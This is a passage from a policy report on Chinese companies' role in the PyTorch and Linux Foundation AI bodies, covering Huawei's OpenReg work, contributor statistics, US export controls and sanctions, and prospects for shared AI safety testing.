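Huawei had help with some of this work. Intel engineers worked on a closely related part, and the published account doesn't break down the 100-odd changes by employer. *torch.accelerator*, by one of those engineers (Yu, 2025), presents a common set of commands that lets a program use whichever accelerator is present without naming Nvidia's.

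### Huawei and the Accelerator Integration Working Group

The main forum for this work is the Accelerator Integration Working Group, under the PyTorch Foundation's Technical Advisory Council (TAC). Fred Li, Huawei's board representative, told the Linux Foundation that Huawei helped start the group. Its minutes record 36 attendances at eight meetings between July and November 2025 (Accelerator Integration Working Group, 2025).

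| Employer | Attendances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 17 | 47% |
| Intel | 6 | 17% |
| Beijing Academy of AI | 3 | 8% |
| Amazon Web Services | 2 | 6% |
| Google | 2 | 6% |
| Moore Threads, a Chinese chip company | 2 | 6% |
| Not stated | 4 | 11% |

Chinese organisations account for 61% of attendances at the working group, compared with 6% on the Trusted AI Committee's lists. The working group's hours also suited them better, because it met at 10 a.m. in China, which is evening in California.

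The group is small, though. Six of the eight meetings had only three or four people, and nobody from a Western company attended either August meeting. Attendance rose to eight in November, when Intel brought a proposal that affected everyone's chips.

Huawei's clearest contribution is OpenReg, a simulated chip that runs on an ordinary processor. Suppose an engineer at Meta changes how PyTorch manages memory, and the change works on Nvidia's chips but breaks the interface that outside chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, use. Without a test, Huawei might discover the problem weeks later, after a release. OpenReg lets PyTorch's automated tests catch it before anyone merges the change, without requiring an Ascend chip.

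An early version of OpenReg already existed when Huawei's Jiawei Li and Zesheng Zong met Intel's Jerome Anand in July 2025. They discussed a new design that drew on Google's and Huawei's plug-ins. Li reported on the new features over the next few months. *OpenReg*, an article that PyTorch (2025) credited to Huawei, recommends the software as the starting point for anyone adding a new chip. The article describes OpenReg as fully integrated into PyTorch's automatic tests in one passage and as still under consideration for them in another.

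PyTorch's official guide for chip developers also uses OpenReg's code throughout. An American start-up that follows the guide will learn from an example that Huawei engineers helped write. This influence is more practical than a board seat, and Huawei would keep it even if it stopped paying its dues.

Other people in the project evidently value the work. Li and Zong both won awards in 2025, according to PyTorch (2025). Red Hat set a goal of leading at least one design decision in what it called the OpenReg working group, which suggests it thought the group's decisions mattered.

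The group has also discussed weaknesses in PyTorch itself. In September 2025, engineers from Huawei, Google and Moore Threads concluded that PyTorch's way of arranging data in memory favours chips that resemble Nvidia's. They agreed that it needs to work better for more specialised designs.

### Intel's proposal for grading chips

Intel's Dmitry Rogozhkin made the November proposal, though Huawei's engineers had been drafting quality guidance since the summer. Each type of chip would be graded "stable", "unstable" or "engineering" according to how well it works with PyTorch. Members were still arguing over better names for the grades.

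A chip company would have to publish its test reports, including results that show whether performance has fallen, but it would not have to give the community any hardware. Zong agreed to organise a trial with several companies and take the results to the TAC.

On 6 November the group didn't discuss two hard questions, how to add or remove a chip and who should judge the results. Two weeks later Rogozhkin had drafted a procedure for promoting and demoting chips. The minutes still don't specify who would judge the results, and it is unclear whether the TAC later adopted the procedure. In September 2026 Fred Li described Ascend as the "first additional platform in PyTorch", but didn't explain what qualified it for that description.

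Even without the grades, the interface does well on the four tests for a shared norm. PyTorch documents it in detail, Chinese and American engineers both worked on it, and anyone can run the OpenReg tests. Conduct has changed too, since chip companies now write their plug-ins for a common route and users no longer need a special line of code for each plug-in. The interface falls short of a fully shared norm only because it has nothing to do with safety.

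Cambricon may be strengthening it further. 新智元's *刚刚，寒武纪拿下PyTorch最高席位，与英伟达同桌* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese news article, reports that the company has contributed to seven parts of PyTorch, including its compiler, data loading and communication between chips. It says Cambricon submits changes to the shared code first rather than saving them for a private version, even though review can take months. It also claims that the foundation's board decides which features enter PyTorch, but the charter forbids this, so the article's account of Cambricon's importance needs some caution.

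Alibaba Cloud keeps its own version of PyTorch close to the shared one and has promised to contribute improvements back, according to the PyTorch Foundation. Private versions are normal for companies of that size, but they become a problem for everyone else if a company never shares its useful improvements, a complaint critics make about some Chinese labs.

### What happened when Meta gave up control

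PyTorch was already free to use when Meta moved it to a foundation in September 2022, so the move mainly changed who controlled its future. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) examined whether this made other companies more willing to contribute.

The researchers expected the largest effect among chip makers. A chip maker might spend a year connecting its product to PyTorch, only for Meta to change the code and break the connection. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A company that builds an app with PyTorch faces less risk because it uses only the public commands, which rarely change much.

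Yue and Nagle collected code changes made by 4,138 people between April 2020 and September 2023. They identified each person's employer from email addresses and online profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand. Because some companies heard about the move privately, they treat April to September 2022 as a transition period and compare the months before that period with the months after.

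The main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If chip makers and app developers both become more active, the cause may be a general rise in interest in AI. If only the chip makers do, the change of control is a more likely cause.

The table uses the study's estimates to work out how many people contributed in an average month. It excludes Meta's employees.

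| Group | People in the study | Active per month before | Active per month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 265 | 26 (9.9%) | 53 (20.2%) |
| Other companies | 304 | 36 (12.0%) | 32 (10.7%) |

The chip makers' participation rate rose by about 10 percentage points and the other companies' rate fell by about one. The difference between the two changes was 11.5 points before rounding. Yue and Nagle put the chip makers' increase at 47%, but they seem to have divided by the later rate. Measured from the earlier rate, participation roughly doubled.

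Chip makers also became more active relative to contributors with no known company. There was no similar shift on TensorFlow, a rival framework that Google still controlled. This makes it less likely that excitement after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 explains the result.

Meta's participation rose during the transition and then dropped sharply, partly because experienced maintainers left. The total number of active contributors therefore increased very little. The size of Meta's drop depends on the starting date. The study also can't show that the transition caused the drop, because Meta may have given up control when it already planned to participate less.

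Board seats don't seem to explain the growth. It came from chip makers that were not on the founding board, while employees of the two specialist chip makers on that board, Nvidia and AMD, became less active as a group. Yue and Nagle see a seat as a sign that a company intends to take part rather than the cause of its contributions. Huawei's case is consistent with this view, since its board vote could not have produced the code its engineers have written or the meetings they have run.

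The study has important limits. It covers one change at one project, and the change affected everyone who worked on PyTorch at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Nagle's laboratory also receives money from the Linux Foundation, which has an interest in the result, although according to the paper the foundation had no part in the study's design or analysis.

The study also reveals little about Chinese chip makers, because its data end a month before Huawei joined the foundation and it classes Huawei as an app developer despite the company's Ascend business. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the most active Chinese companies in the data, made only 60 changes to PyTorch between them, compared with Meta's 52,851. The same three made 291 changes to TensorFlow, so they were not simply unwilling to contribute to American projects.

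These counts probably miss some Chinese work, because engineers may use personal email addresses and plug-ins such as torch_npu are stored in other repositories. Even so, Chinese companies contributed very little to PyTorch's shared code before 2023. Most of the PyTorch work Huawei is now known for came later.

### Contributions in 2025 and 2026

Activity has grown greatly since then, especially at vLLM, the PyTorch Foundation project that runs trained models efficiently for many users at once. The project merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, or about 64 a day (vLLM, 2026). But estimates of how many people and organisations contribute vary widely.

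| Source | Contributors | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Tyler Michael Smith, a core maintainer | Over 2,000 | Over 50 "major companies" |
| Mark Collier, head of the PyTorch Foundation | Over 12,000 | Over 1,300 |
| LFX Insights, PyTorch Foundation page | 24,680 | 2,603 |
| LFX Insights, vLLM page | Not given | 5,497 |

Smith's *Project Update* probably counts people who had written code and leaves out smaller employers. Collier's *Co-Evolution* takes its figures from LFX Insights, whose own pages now show much higher ones. The LFX Insights page for the foundation also disagrees with the one for *vLLM*. The vLLM page reports that 952 active maintainers can merge code, which is very hard to believe. None of these totals is a good measure of how much work a particular company does.

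Collier also lists chip companies that contribute to PyTorch and vLLM. At least six of the 39 names for PyTorch are Chinese: Huawei, Cambricon, Iluvatar CoreX, Enflame, Phytium and ChangXin Memory. Six of the 23 for vLLM are Chinese, including Moore Threads and Sanechips, ZTE's chip business. The lists show how widely Chinese chip companies take part, but they don't give each employer's share of the contributions, and a company might be listed alongside Nvidia for a single correction to the documentation.

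Individual pieces of work are more informative. vLLM published an account of how engineers made Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 run up to 2.8 times as fast. Wentao Ye of Red Hat and Canlin Guo of Huawei were among the authors, along with several people from the start-up Inferact. An American company and a Chinese one cooperated on difficult engineering, presumably because both had customers who wanted the result.

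Companies can also gain influence by paying for tests. Luca Antiga, who chaired the TAC, told the PyTorch Foundation (2026) that PyTorch's automatic testing costs more than $1.5 million a month, which is over four times the annual fee for a Platinum seat. Meta and Amazon Web Services pay the most, followed by Nvidia, AMD and others, but Antiga named no Chinese company. The TAC wants more organisations to share the bill, and a Chinese company that paid a large part of it would be much harder to replace.

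### The figure of 250 Chinese organisations

In September 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that more than 250 organisations in China contribute to PyTorch Foundation projects. It did not list them, state the period covered or explain how it counted them. The figure probably comes from LFX Insights, since Collier used that tool for his other totals, but this is a guess.

LFX Insights' *Glossary* defines organisations to include universities, foundations and government agencies as well as companies. According to another project's page on LFX Insights, an organisation counts as active if it has at least one active contributor during the period.

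"Contribute" can be just as broad. LFX Insights' *Code contributions & Collaborations* counts both code and comments on a proposed change as code contributions. A separate category includes bug reports and chat messages. If the Linux Foundation used both categories, a student at a Chinese university who reported one bug could add an organisation to the total.

The tool can also assign people to the wrong employer. It relies on email addresses, public profiles and some automated matching. LFX Insights' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a goal of at least 90% correct data. Errors could push the total up or down, since someone who uses a private address may be left out and someone with an old profile may be counted under a former employer.

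The claim is plausible because China has many companies and universities that work on AI, but it doesn't show that the 250 organisations have any influence. A more useful count would cover a fixed year and show, for each employer, how many changes its staff wrote, how many of other companies' changes they reviewed, and how many of its staff were maintainers. Reviews are particularly important because a company that only submits code for its own chip is mostly helping itself.

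### Whether the habit could spread to safety

There is some reason for optimism, because engineers from Huawei and Intel already know each other and have a working routine for writing a proposal, testing it and publishing the results. The proposed chip grades also resemble a safety norm in form, since they combine written criteria with public evidence. If the group can agree on how to test chips, it should find it easier to agree on tests for models.

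But the incentives for safety testing are very different. Huawei gains customers when Ascend works with PyTorch, so it has good reason to do the work even if nobody else does. A safety test may lose a company customers by revealing a fault or delaying a release, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Users also notice immediately when a chip doesn't work, but a model with a dangerous weakness may seem fine for months.

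The working group's members are experts in memory and compilers, and most probably have no authority over what their employers' model developers test or publish. Tencent's policy staff joined the Trusted AI Committee and Huawei's engineers work on PyTorch, but neither company is known to have combined its policy and engineering work.

PyTorch's Security Working Group is the closest thing to a joint effort between American and Chinese companies, though it is unclear whether any Chinese company takes part. According to Antiga, the group had recently formed as of January 2026 and was working on how to handle publicly listed vulnerabilities and attacks through the software that PyTorch depends on. This is ordinary software security, but a flaw in PyTorch could affect both American and Chinese models.

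Chip testing could also lead to a modest safety project. vLLM's engineers have found that a code change can slightly alter a model's answers on one type of chip and not on others, and the same could be true of safety behaviour. If a model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests on an Nvidia chip but only 960 on an Ascend chip, it would give 40 dangerous answers instead of 10, and a developer who tested only on Nvidia's hardware would not know. Chip companies could add a comparison of refusal rates to their existing tests without first agreeing on a general theory of AI safety.

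Several kinds of evidence would show that the habit had spread:

- Engineers from a Chinese and a Western company write a safety test together, and the project's maintainers merge it.
- Both companies run the test on their own products and publish the results, including bad ones.
- One of them fixes a fault or delays a release because of a result.
- The work continues after the engineers who started it have moved to other jobs.

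None of this appears to have happened yet. The chip grades could provide an early hint, because the group may eventually have to refuse the top grade to a company that pays for a board seat. If it can't do that over a slow or unreliable chip, it is unlikely to do so over an unsafe model.

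## Sanctions, export controls and political pressure as tests of durability

Huawei has belonged to at least one of the Linux Foundation's AI bodies throughout the seven years since the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. This is possible because American export rules don't cover technology that is freely available to everyone, which includes most of the foundations' work. Treasury sanctions are much stricter. A group of developers with Russian links lost their roles in the Linux kernel because of them in 2024, and a Chinese company under such sanctions would probably lose its membership too. Even under the export rules, private exchanges have less protection than public ones, and some safety work has to be private.

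### The exclusion for published technology

The Entity List names foreign organisations that American officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them goods, software or technology covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) needs a licence, which the Commerce Department often refuses. Even explaining a technology to a foreign engineer in a meeting can count as an export.

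But a listing does not affect items outside the EAR. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, most unclassified software and technology falls outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which includes being posted on a public website.

Suppose that an engineer at Google fixes a fault in PyTorch:

- If the engineer posts the fix in PyTorch's public repository, it is published. Huawei's engineers can download it, use it and discuss it there.
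- If the engineer emails the fix to Huawei and nobody ever posts it, it isn't published, and the email may need a licence.
- If Google wants to sell Huawei chips that run the improved software, the exclusion is no help, because a chip isn't published information.

The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* applies the exclusion to published code, specifications and hardware designs. It adds that meetings about business, events or marketing are outside the EAR anyway. In 2019 the foundation said that membership fees were also outside the EAR. An American foundation can therefore accept Huawei's dues, give it a board seat and discuss the budget with it in private.

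The Linux Foundation stands to benefit from this reading, but the rule's text supports it for published code. The foundation also considers a change unlikely. Its guidance describes ending the exclusion as "a major shift in existing policy" and mentions no current discussion of doing so.

### Private exchanges, standards and encryption

Private technical discussions are riskier. The Linux Foundation's *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities* warns that they may not meet the requirement for public availability and recommends keeping technical conversations open. A governing board can discuss fees in private, but a representative who described an unpublished chip design at the same meeting could create a legal problem.

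This matters more for safety than for ordinary software. Suppose Microsoft and Huawei want to compare ways of tricking their models into helping with a cyberattack. Publishing the details would help attackers, so the companies would have good reason to exchange them privately. But Huawei's listing covers everything subject to the EAR, including everyday technology that most other Chinese companies can receive without a licence. It might be unclear whether a particular test result counts as technology, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise Microsoft not to send it.

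Early warnings about security flaws raise a similar question. Some projects tell known users about a fix, typically up to two weeks before they publish it. The Linux Foundation (2019) argued that the part of the rule on material submitted for publication allows this. The argument is reasonable but not certain, because the examples in that part include journals, researchers and conference organisers but not software companies, although they aren't meant to be exhaustive. The newer guidance suggests that projects consider making these exchanges public once a fix is available. The Open Secure AI Alliance would have to deal with this question as well as China's rule on reporting flaws to the government.

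A newer exclusion, which Commerce set out in July 2024, may be more useful for safety work. It lets companies share some unpublished technology with Entity List companies while they write or apply a technical standard. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* explains that three conditions must all hold:

1. The company releases the technology for work on a standard, which can include maintaining the standard and checking whether products meet it.
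2. The technology isn't on Commerce's control list, or is in one of a few permitted categories, such as some types of encryption.
3. The standard is already public, or the participants intend to publish it.

A set of safety tests for AI models could well qualify as a standard, because the definition includes rules and guidelines for products and the processes behind them. The group does not have to be a traditional standards body, so LF AI & Data could have Huawei and IBM draft a test in private, provided that the minutes record their plan to publish it and they leave out tightly controlled subjects such as advanced chip design. No AI safety group is known to have relied on this export-control exclusion for standards work yet.

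Encryption has its own rules because published encryption software can remain under the EAR. In 2019, open-source projects that used encryption had to send their web address to Commerce and the National Security Agency. The Linux Foundation posts these notices, including one for the Accord Project from October 2019. The foundation's *Understanding US Export Controls and Open Source Projects (2021 Update)* (2021) describes a rule change that reduced the paperwork. Now only projects with non-standard encryption may need to send a notice. Projects that distribute ready-to-run encryption software should also publish its source code. These requirements are little work for a well-run foundation and no real obstacle to Chinese membership.

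### Which companies are on the American lists

The Pentagon publishes a separate list of "Chinese military companies". The table's entries come from the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published on 10 June. SASAC is the Chinese body that oversees state-owned companies, and MIIT is China's industry ministry.

| Company | Entity List | Pentagon list | Pentagon's stated reason |
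|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Yes, since May 2019 | Yes | Links to SASAC and MIIT |
| ZTE | Removed in 2017; no known listing since | No | – |
| Tencent | No known listing | Yes | Indirect link to the Chinese military |
| Baidu | No known listing | Yes | Links to SASAC and MIIT |
| Alibaba | Singapore unit Apex, since November 2026; no known listing of the parent | Yes | Links to SASAC and MIIT |
| Ant Group | No known listing | No | – |
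| Cambricon | Yes, since December 2022; no known removal | No | – |

Commerce changes the Entity List often, so "no known listing" is weaker than official clearance. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that Commerce recently added Apex alongside Megaspeed. Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Alibaba called the decision "erroneous", denied diverting restricted chips and promised to use all legal avenues.

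The Pentagon list has no direct effect on foundation membership. Since 30 June 2026 it has generally barred the Pentagon from signing or renewing contracts with the listed companies, but Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense adds major technology automotive and biotechnology firms* (2026) predicts little immediate impact because of the kinds of companies involved. A ban on some indirect purchases follows in June 2027. Defence contractors may then ask whether software containing a listed company's contributions is still safe to sell, and the answer could affect how welcome those contributions are.

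Being on the Pentagon list also makes the Treasury more likely to restrict American investment in a company, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Huawei has been on the Treasury's investment list since 2021. That list bars Americans from trading a company's securities, but not from writing code with its engineers.

The foundations have continued to admit companies after the U.S. government listed them. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) announced Alibaba's membership two months after the Pentagon listed the company. The PyTorch Foundation gave Cambricon a Platinum seat in September 2026, almost four years after the Commerce Department listed it. These admissions are stronger evidence of durability than Huawei's continued membership, which may reflect inertia rather than a new decision.

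### Huawei after May 2019

The US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to its Entity List in May 2019. The most visible result was that Google withdrew its own apps and support from new Huawei phones. inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* explains that the listing didn't affect the open-source part of Android, which Huawei could still use.

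Foundations had to decide quickly whether Huawei could stay. On 23 May 2019 the Linux Foundation said in a statement that its code, meetings and dues were outside the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Eclipse Foundation (2019) reached the same conclusion four days later.

IEEE, a large association of engineers, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing unpublished papers, then reversed the decision within days, after the US Commerce Department clarified the rules. The rules were a problem for IEEE because peer review is confidential, whereas most open-source code review is public.

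The listing affected how some foundations worked. In June the Continuous Delivery Foundation (2019), a Linux Foundation body for software-release tools, told its community to keep technical meetings open to the public. It cited the Huawei statement and the need for particular care with encryption. This probably made its work easier for everyone to follow, but it also left less room for confidential discussions.

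Huawei kept its seat at LF AI & Data, and its employees soon won elections there. Later American restrictions, beginning in 2020, made it much harder for Huawei to have advanced chips manufactured abroad, and the company put more effort into its own Ascend chips. Ascend needed good software, which for most AI developers meant PyTorch. The restrictions may therefore have given Huawei even more reason to stay in the foundation and cooperate on open-source software, although the company hasn't cited this as its reason.

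A year earlier, in April 2018, the Commerce Department had banned American exports to ZTE for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The ban came weeks after ZTE helped found what is now LF AI & Data, and ZTE had to suspend its main operations until the department lifted the ban in July. ZTE remained a member of the foundation and contributed its Adlik project in 2019.

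Smaller Chinese participants have also stayed active after the US Commerce Department added them to its Entity List. It added 4Paradigm in March 2023, the chip company Moore Threads that October and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in March 2025. A 4Paradigm employee led LF AI & Data's outreach committee in the year after the company was added. Engineers from Moore Threads and BAAI attended PyTorch's Accelerator Integration Working Group in the second half of 2025. The exclusion is therefore useful to smaller organizations as well as to a large company with extensive legal resources.

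### The Linux kernel removals of October 2024

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a file called MAINTAINERS that lists who looks after each part of it and where other developers should send proposed changes. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, submitted a change that deleted eleven Russian developers from the file. In the accompanying note, he cited unspecified compliance requirements and offered to restore people who could provide enough documentation.

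Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final decision on the kernel, supported the removals. Other developers objected that the change was made with little discussion and that volunteers who had maintained code for years deserved an explanation. Another senior developer soon explained that the problem was American sanctions on the removed developers' employers. The Linux Foundation's full account, *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), came three months later. LWN.net's *The Linux Foundation on global regulations and sanctions* describes it as the reasoning behind the removals.

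The sanctions came from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC publishes a list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), and Americans may not do business with anyone on it unless an exemption or licence applies. The rules are stricter than the export controls in several ways:

- Making code public doesn't automatically exempt the work. OFAC generally exempts existing information, such as a finished piece of code, but helping someone to improve that code could count as providing a service.
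- A company is covered if SDNs own at least half of it, even if its own name isn't on the list.
- Liability is strict, so a developer can break the rules without knowing that they apply.

Huawei's developers could continue to work on the Linux kernel because the Entity List does not by itself exclude a listed company's developers. The Russian developers lost their formal roles because their employers were subject to a different law, not because of their work as engineers.

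Their existing code stayed in the kernel, and the licence still let them use and copy Linux. But they lost roles that, like a PyTorch maintainer's, normally belong to the person rather than the employer. The kernel's rules did not protect them once the law applied.

In April 2025, developers of OpenBMC, a Linux Foundation project that makes software for managing servers, discussed the same guidance in a thread about some of their maintainers and contributors. Fertser (2025), in *Update on some maintainers / contributors*, picked out the passages most relevant to the project, including the warning to be careful about whom developers interact with. It is unclear what the project decided.

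### If the Treasury sanctioned Huawei

The Treasury has not put Huawei on the SDN List. A listing would disrupt far more than open-source software, because banks and suppliers around the world would have to cut off a huge company. It therefore seems fairly unlikely, but it would be the hardest realistic test of the foundations. OFAC has not clearly explained how its rules apply to open source, so the table gives likely outcomes based on the Linux Foundation's guidance.

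| Activity | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Paying dues and sitting on a board | Would have to stop, since membership is a contract and involves money |
| Futurewei's separate membership | Would also have to stop if Huawei owns at least half of Futurewei |
| Code that Huawei has already contributed | Could stay |
| An unsolicited fix for a general fault | Acceptable in principle, without a discussion with Huawei |
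| Designing or reviewing code together | Would probably count as a service to Huawei |
| New code to make Ascend chips work | Would probably be prohibited, even if it came through a third party |
| Following a published safety test | Would probably be allowed |

If Huawei and Futurewei left LF AI & Data, the board would immediately need a new chair, and the Generative AI Commons would lose Anni Lai as co-chair. If a non-Chinese company then won Futurewei's elected seat and nobody replaced Huawei, the Chinese share of board votes would probably fall from three in seven, as of May 2026, to one in six.

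PyTorch's loss would be mainly technical. The Accelerator Integration Working Group would lose its most active member, because its meetings are the kind of two-way discussion that the Linux Foundation advises developers to avoid with an SDN. OpenReg, the simulated chip, could remain because it is already public and useful to everyone, but other companies would have to maintain it.

PyTorch might not be able to accept even an unsolicited fix. It asks contributors to sign an agreement about rights in their code, and the Linux Foundation's guidance treats such an agreement with a Specially Designated National (SDN) as prohibited. A Huawei engineer who found a dangerous fault and wrote a correct fix could have no lawful way to contribute it. An American engineer who learned about the fault might be able to write a separate fix, but would have to be careful about asking Huawei for more details.

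Whether sanctions on one company extended to its affiliates would depend on ownership. If the Treasury sanctioned Alibaba, Ant Group would not automatically be covered, because Alibaba owns less than half of it. Ant could still lose its membership if other sanctioned parties owned enough of the rest to bring the combined stake to half, or if the foundation preferred not to take the risk.

A published safety norm could remain in use even if the companies that wrote it could no longer work together. Suppose IBM and Huawei had already agreed on a set of tests and published them. Huawei could probably keep running the tests and publishing its results, and IBM could read them. But if the tests became outdated, the two companies couldn't work together to improve them and could only read what the other published.

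The Treasury could reduce the harm by licensing joint work on safety or giving companies time to finish it. A general promise that open source is welcome wouldn't be enough, because members and their employees could still face large fines. Complying with US sanctions might also create legal risk in China, which since 2021 has allowed its companies to sue organisations that help to carry out certain foreign sanctions. A Western member with a large Chinese business could therefore face legal trouble in both countries.

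### The affiliates rule and pressure from Congress

In September 2025, Commerce also published an affiliates rule that would automatically extend the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule for a year that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

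If the rule returns, it will extend existing restrictions to more Chinese companies, which will need licences for chips and private technology. It won't change the treatment of published code. The rule covers the subsidiaries of a listed company but not its parent, so the listing of Apex would not extend to its parent, Alibaba.

Congress has been more concerned with Chinese models than with the foundations. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The Select Committee announced the investigation on its website under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

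The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to the telecoms equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American networks. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairs think models could be harder to remove because developers can copy, modify and rename them. The comparison is awkward for LF AI & Data, where Huawei and ZTE are the only founding companies still on the board.

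The investigation made 12 recommendations, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). One is for an "AI bill of materials", a list of what goes into an AI product. Others would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and have the government evaluate them systematically. None of the recommendations Smalley describes concerns foundation membership. A separate bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

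These proposals could still affect the foundations. If federal contractors had to drop Chinese models, for example, Red Hat would have less reason to work with Huawei on speeding them up. But systematic evaluation might help shared safety norms, because a Chinese developer that wanted to reassure American customers would have a reason to help design credible tests and publish its results.

There is no known official demand that an AI foundation expel its Chinese members or refuse new ones. The closest precedent concerns RISC-V, an open design for the basic instructions that a chip follows. In 2023 several members of Congress pressed the Biden administration to restrict American companies' work on RISC-V with China, and one proposed requiring an export licence for it. The Commerce Department said in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but no licensing rule is known to have followed.

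The RISC-V proposal shows how Congress might target an AI foundation without mentioning its membership rules. If working with Huawei on PyTorch required a licence, Huawei could still pay its dues, but its engineers would have almost nobody to collaborate with. Such a requirement would also need a major change to the published-technology exclusion, and American companies that depend on open source would surely oppose it.

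### OpenAtom and China's own limits

Chinese companies have a domestic alternative if American foundations become too risky. The OpenAtom Foundation began in Beijing in 2020 under MIIT supervision, with support from companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Its best-known projects are OpenHarmony and openEuler, two operating systems that began at Huawei.

So far OpenAtom has supplemented the American foundations more than it has replaced them. A Chinese company can easily take part in both, as Huawei has, and doing so gives it wider access.

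OpenAtom is a less promising place for Chinese and Western companies to agree on safety norms. US export controls normally exclude published work, wherever the foundation is registered, so the main obstacle is political. The Pentagon cites links to MIIT, the ministry that supervises OpenAtom, in its reasons for listing Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu. An American company's lawyers would probably be nervous about the foundation for the same reason, even if all its code were public.

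Moving an existing foundation to a neutral country would help only a little. RISC-V's foundation moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure its members. But American companies and citizens must obey American sanctions wherever a foundation is registered, so PyTorch would have much the same difficulty with a sanctioned Huawei even if PyTorch's foundation were based in Geneva.

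If Chinese companies had to leave, PyTorch's licence would let them keep developing their own copy, perhaps at OpenAtom. This would protect their products, but the two versions would gradually diverge. A safety test written for one might stop working on the other, and each side would be slower to learn about faults that the other had fixed.

Beijing both encourages open-source work and limits what companies may share. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". This gives Chinese companies a political reason to be active in foreign foundations. But since 2020 China has required export licences for some AI technology, including certain recommendation and voice systems. Officials have also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

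Restrictions on the best Chinese models would hurt safety work even if every Chinese company kept its board seat. Independent tests are most valuable for the most capable systems, but Western researchers could no longer run them on these models and would have to rely on what the developers chose to tell them.

### Legal pressure has not followed the same pattern as departures

American restrictions do not seem to have driven Chinese companies out of LF AI & Data. Huawei and ZTE stayed, although they faced the most severe US export restrictions. Baidu had left the board by late 2025, several months before the Pentagon listed it. Tencent's recorded work on trusted AI faded after early 2021, and the Pentagon didn't list the company until January 2025.

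Tencent and Baidu are not known to have left because they expected trouble or because officials pressured them privately, though either is possible. Several Western founders also left. No legal reason has been reported for the end of the Trusted AI Committee. Its members met mostly in open calls and published their principles, so the export rules gave them little reason to stop.

If member companies stopped working together on safety, this could be much harder to see than one of them leaving. A company might privately tell its staff not to discuss unpublished test results with Huawei. The board page would stay the same, and both companies would still pay their dues. The first sign might be that their engineers stopped attending the same meetings.

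## What participants and analysts say the foundations are for

Chinese companies mostly say they join AI foundations to get their chips supported and to reach more developers. They make their safety promises elsewhere, usually in bodies linked to the Chinese government. Several Western visitors have described how the labs see safety and open source, but most have a stake in the subject. None of them argues that foundations are a good place for Chinese and Western companies to agree on safety rules.

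### Matt White's eight days in China

Matt White is the Linux Foundation's Global CTO of AI, holds the same post at the PyTorch Foundation and LF AI & Data, and was lead author of the Model Openness Framework. In late April 2026, White visited about ten AI labs in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group.

White reports in *Eight Days in China* that most major labs have safety researchers doing genuine work, mainly on content moderation, regulatory compliance and preventing misuse. White heard little about long-term alignment, the problem of keeping much more capable systems under human control. White attributes this to different institutional priorities and regulatory pressures, and perhaps to a more empirical attitude towards problems that haven't appeared yet.

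White wants the global safety community to discuss this difference directly with the Chinese labs, but doesn't suggest a role for the foundations. The article's closing recommendations cover Chinese contributors, feedback between labs and projects, model licences, robotics and keeping open source free of export controls. None is about safety, which is a notable gap because few people are in a better position than White to propose a shared safety test.

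White also has a professional reason to describe the labs favourably. Two of the hosts, Alibaba Cloud and Ant, joined the PyTorch Foundation within five months of the visit. White says the opinions are personal, and the article includes criticism that a sales pitch would probably leave out.

The main criticism is that Chinese labs take more from shared software than they give back. They reliably contribute bug fixes, but they often keep new features in private copies, especially the ideas behind their best models. White doesn't see this as bad faith, and says Chinese engineers need time and permission to contribute and project maintainers need to do more to involve them. One engineer at Z.ai spends a month before each launch making sure the new model runs well in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. But an engineer also told White that the commercial team was quietly resisting how much the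 engineers released.

Private copies could also be a problem for safety. If a Chinese lab found a way to stop its AI agent from breaking into websites but added the fix only to its own copy of the software, an American team with the same problem would have to solve it again, and its users would be exposed in the meantime.

White comes close to this argument at the end of the article, where he or she warns of two separate AI ecosystems, "each making the same mistakes twice". But White's claim that entity lists and export controls don't affect open source is too optimistic, given the limits on private exchanges and the stricter Treasury sanctions.

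### What the other visitors noticed

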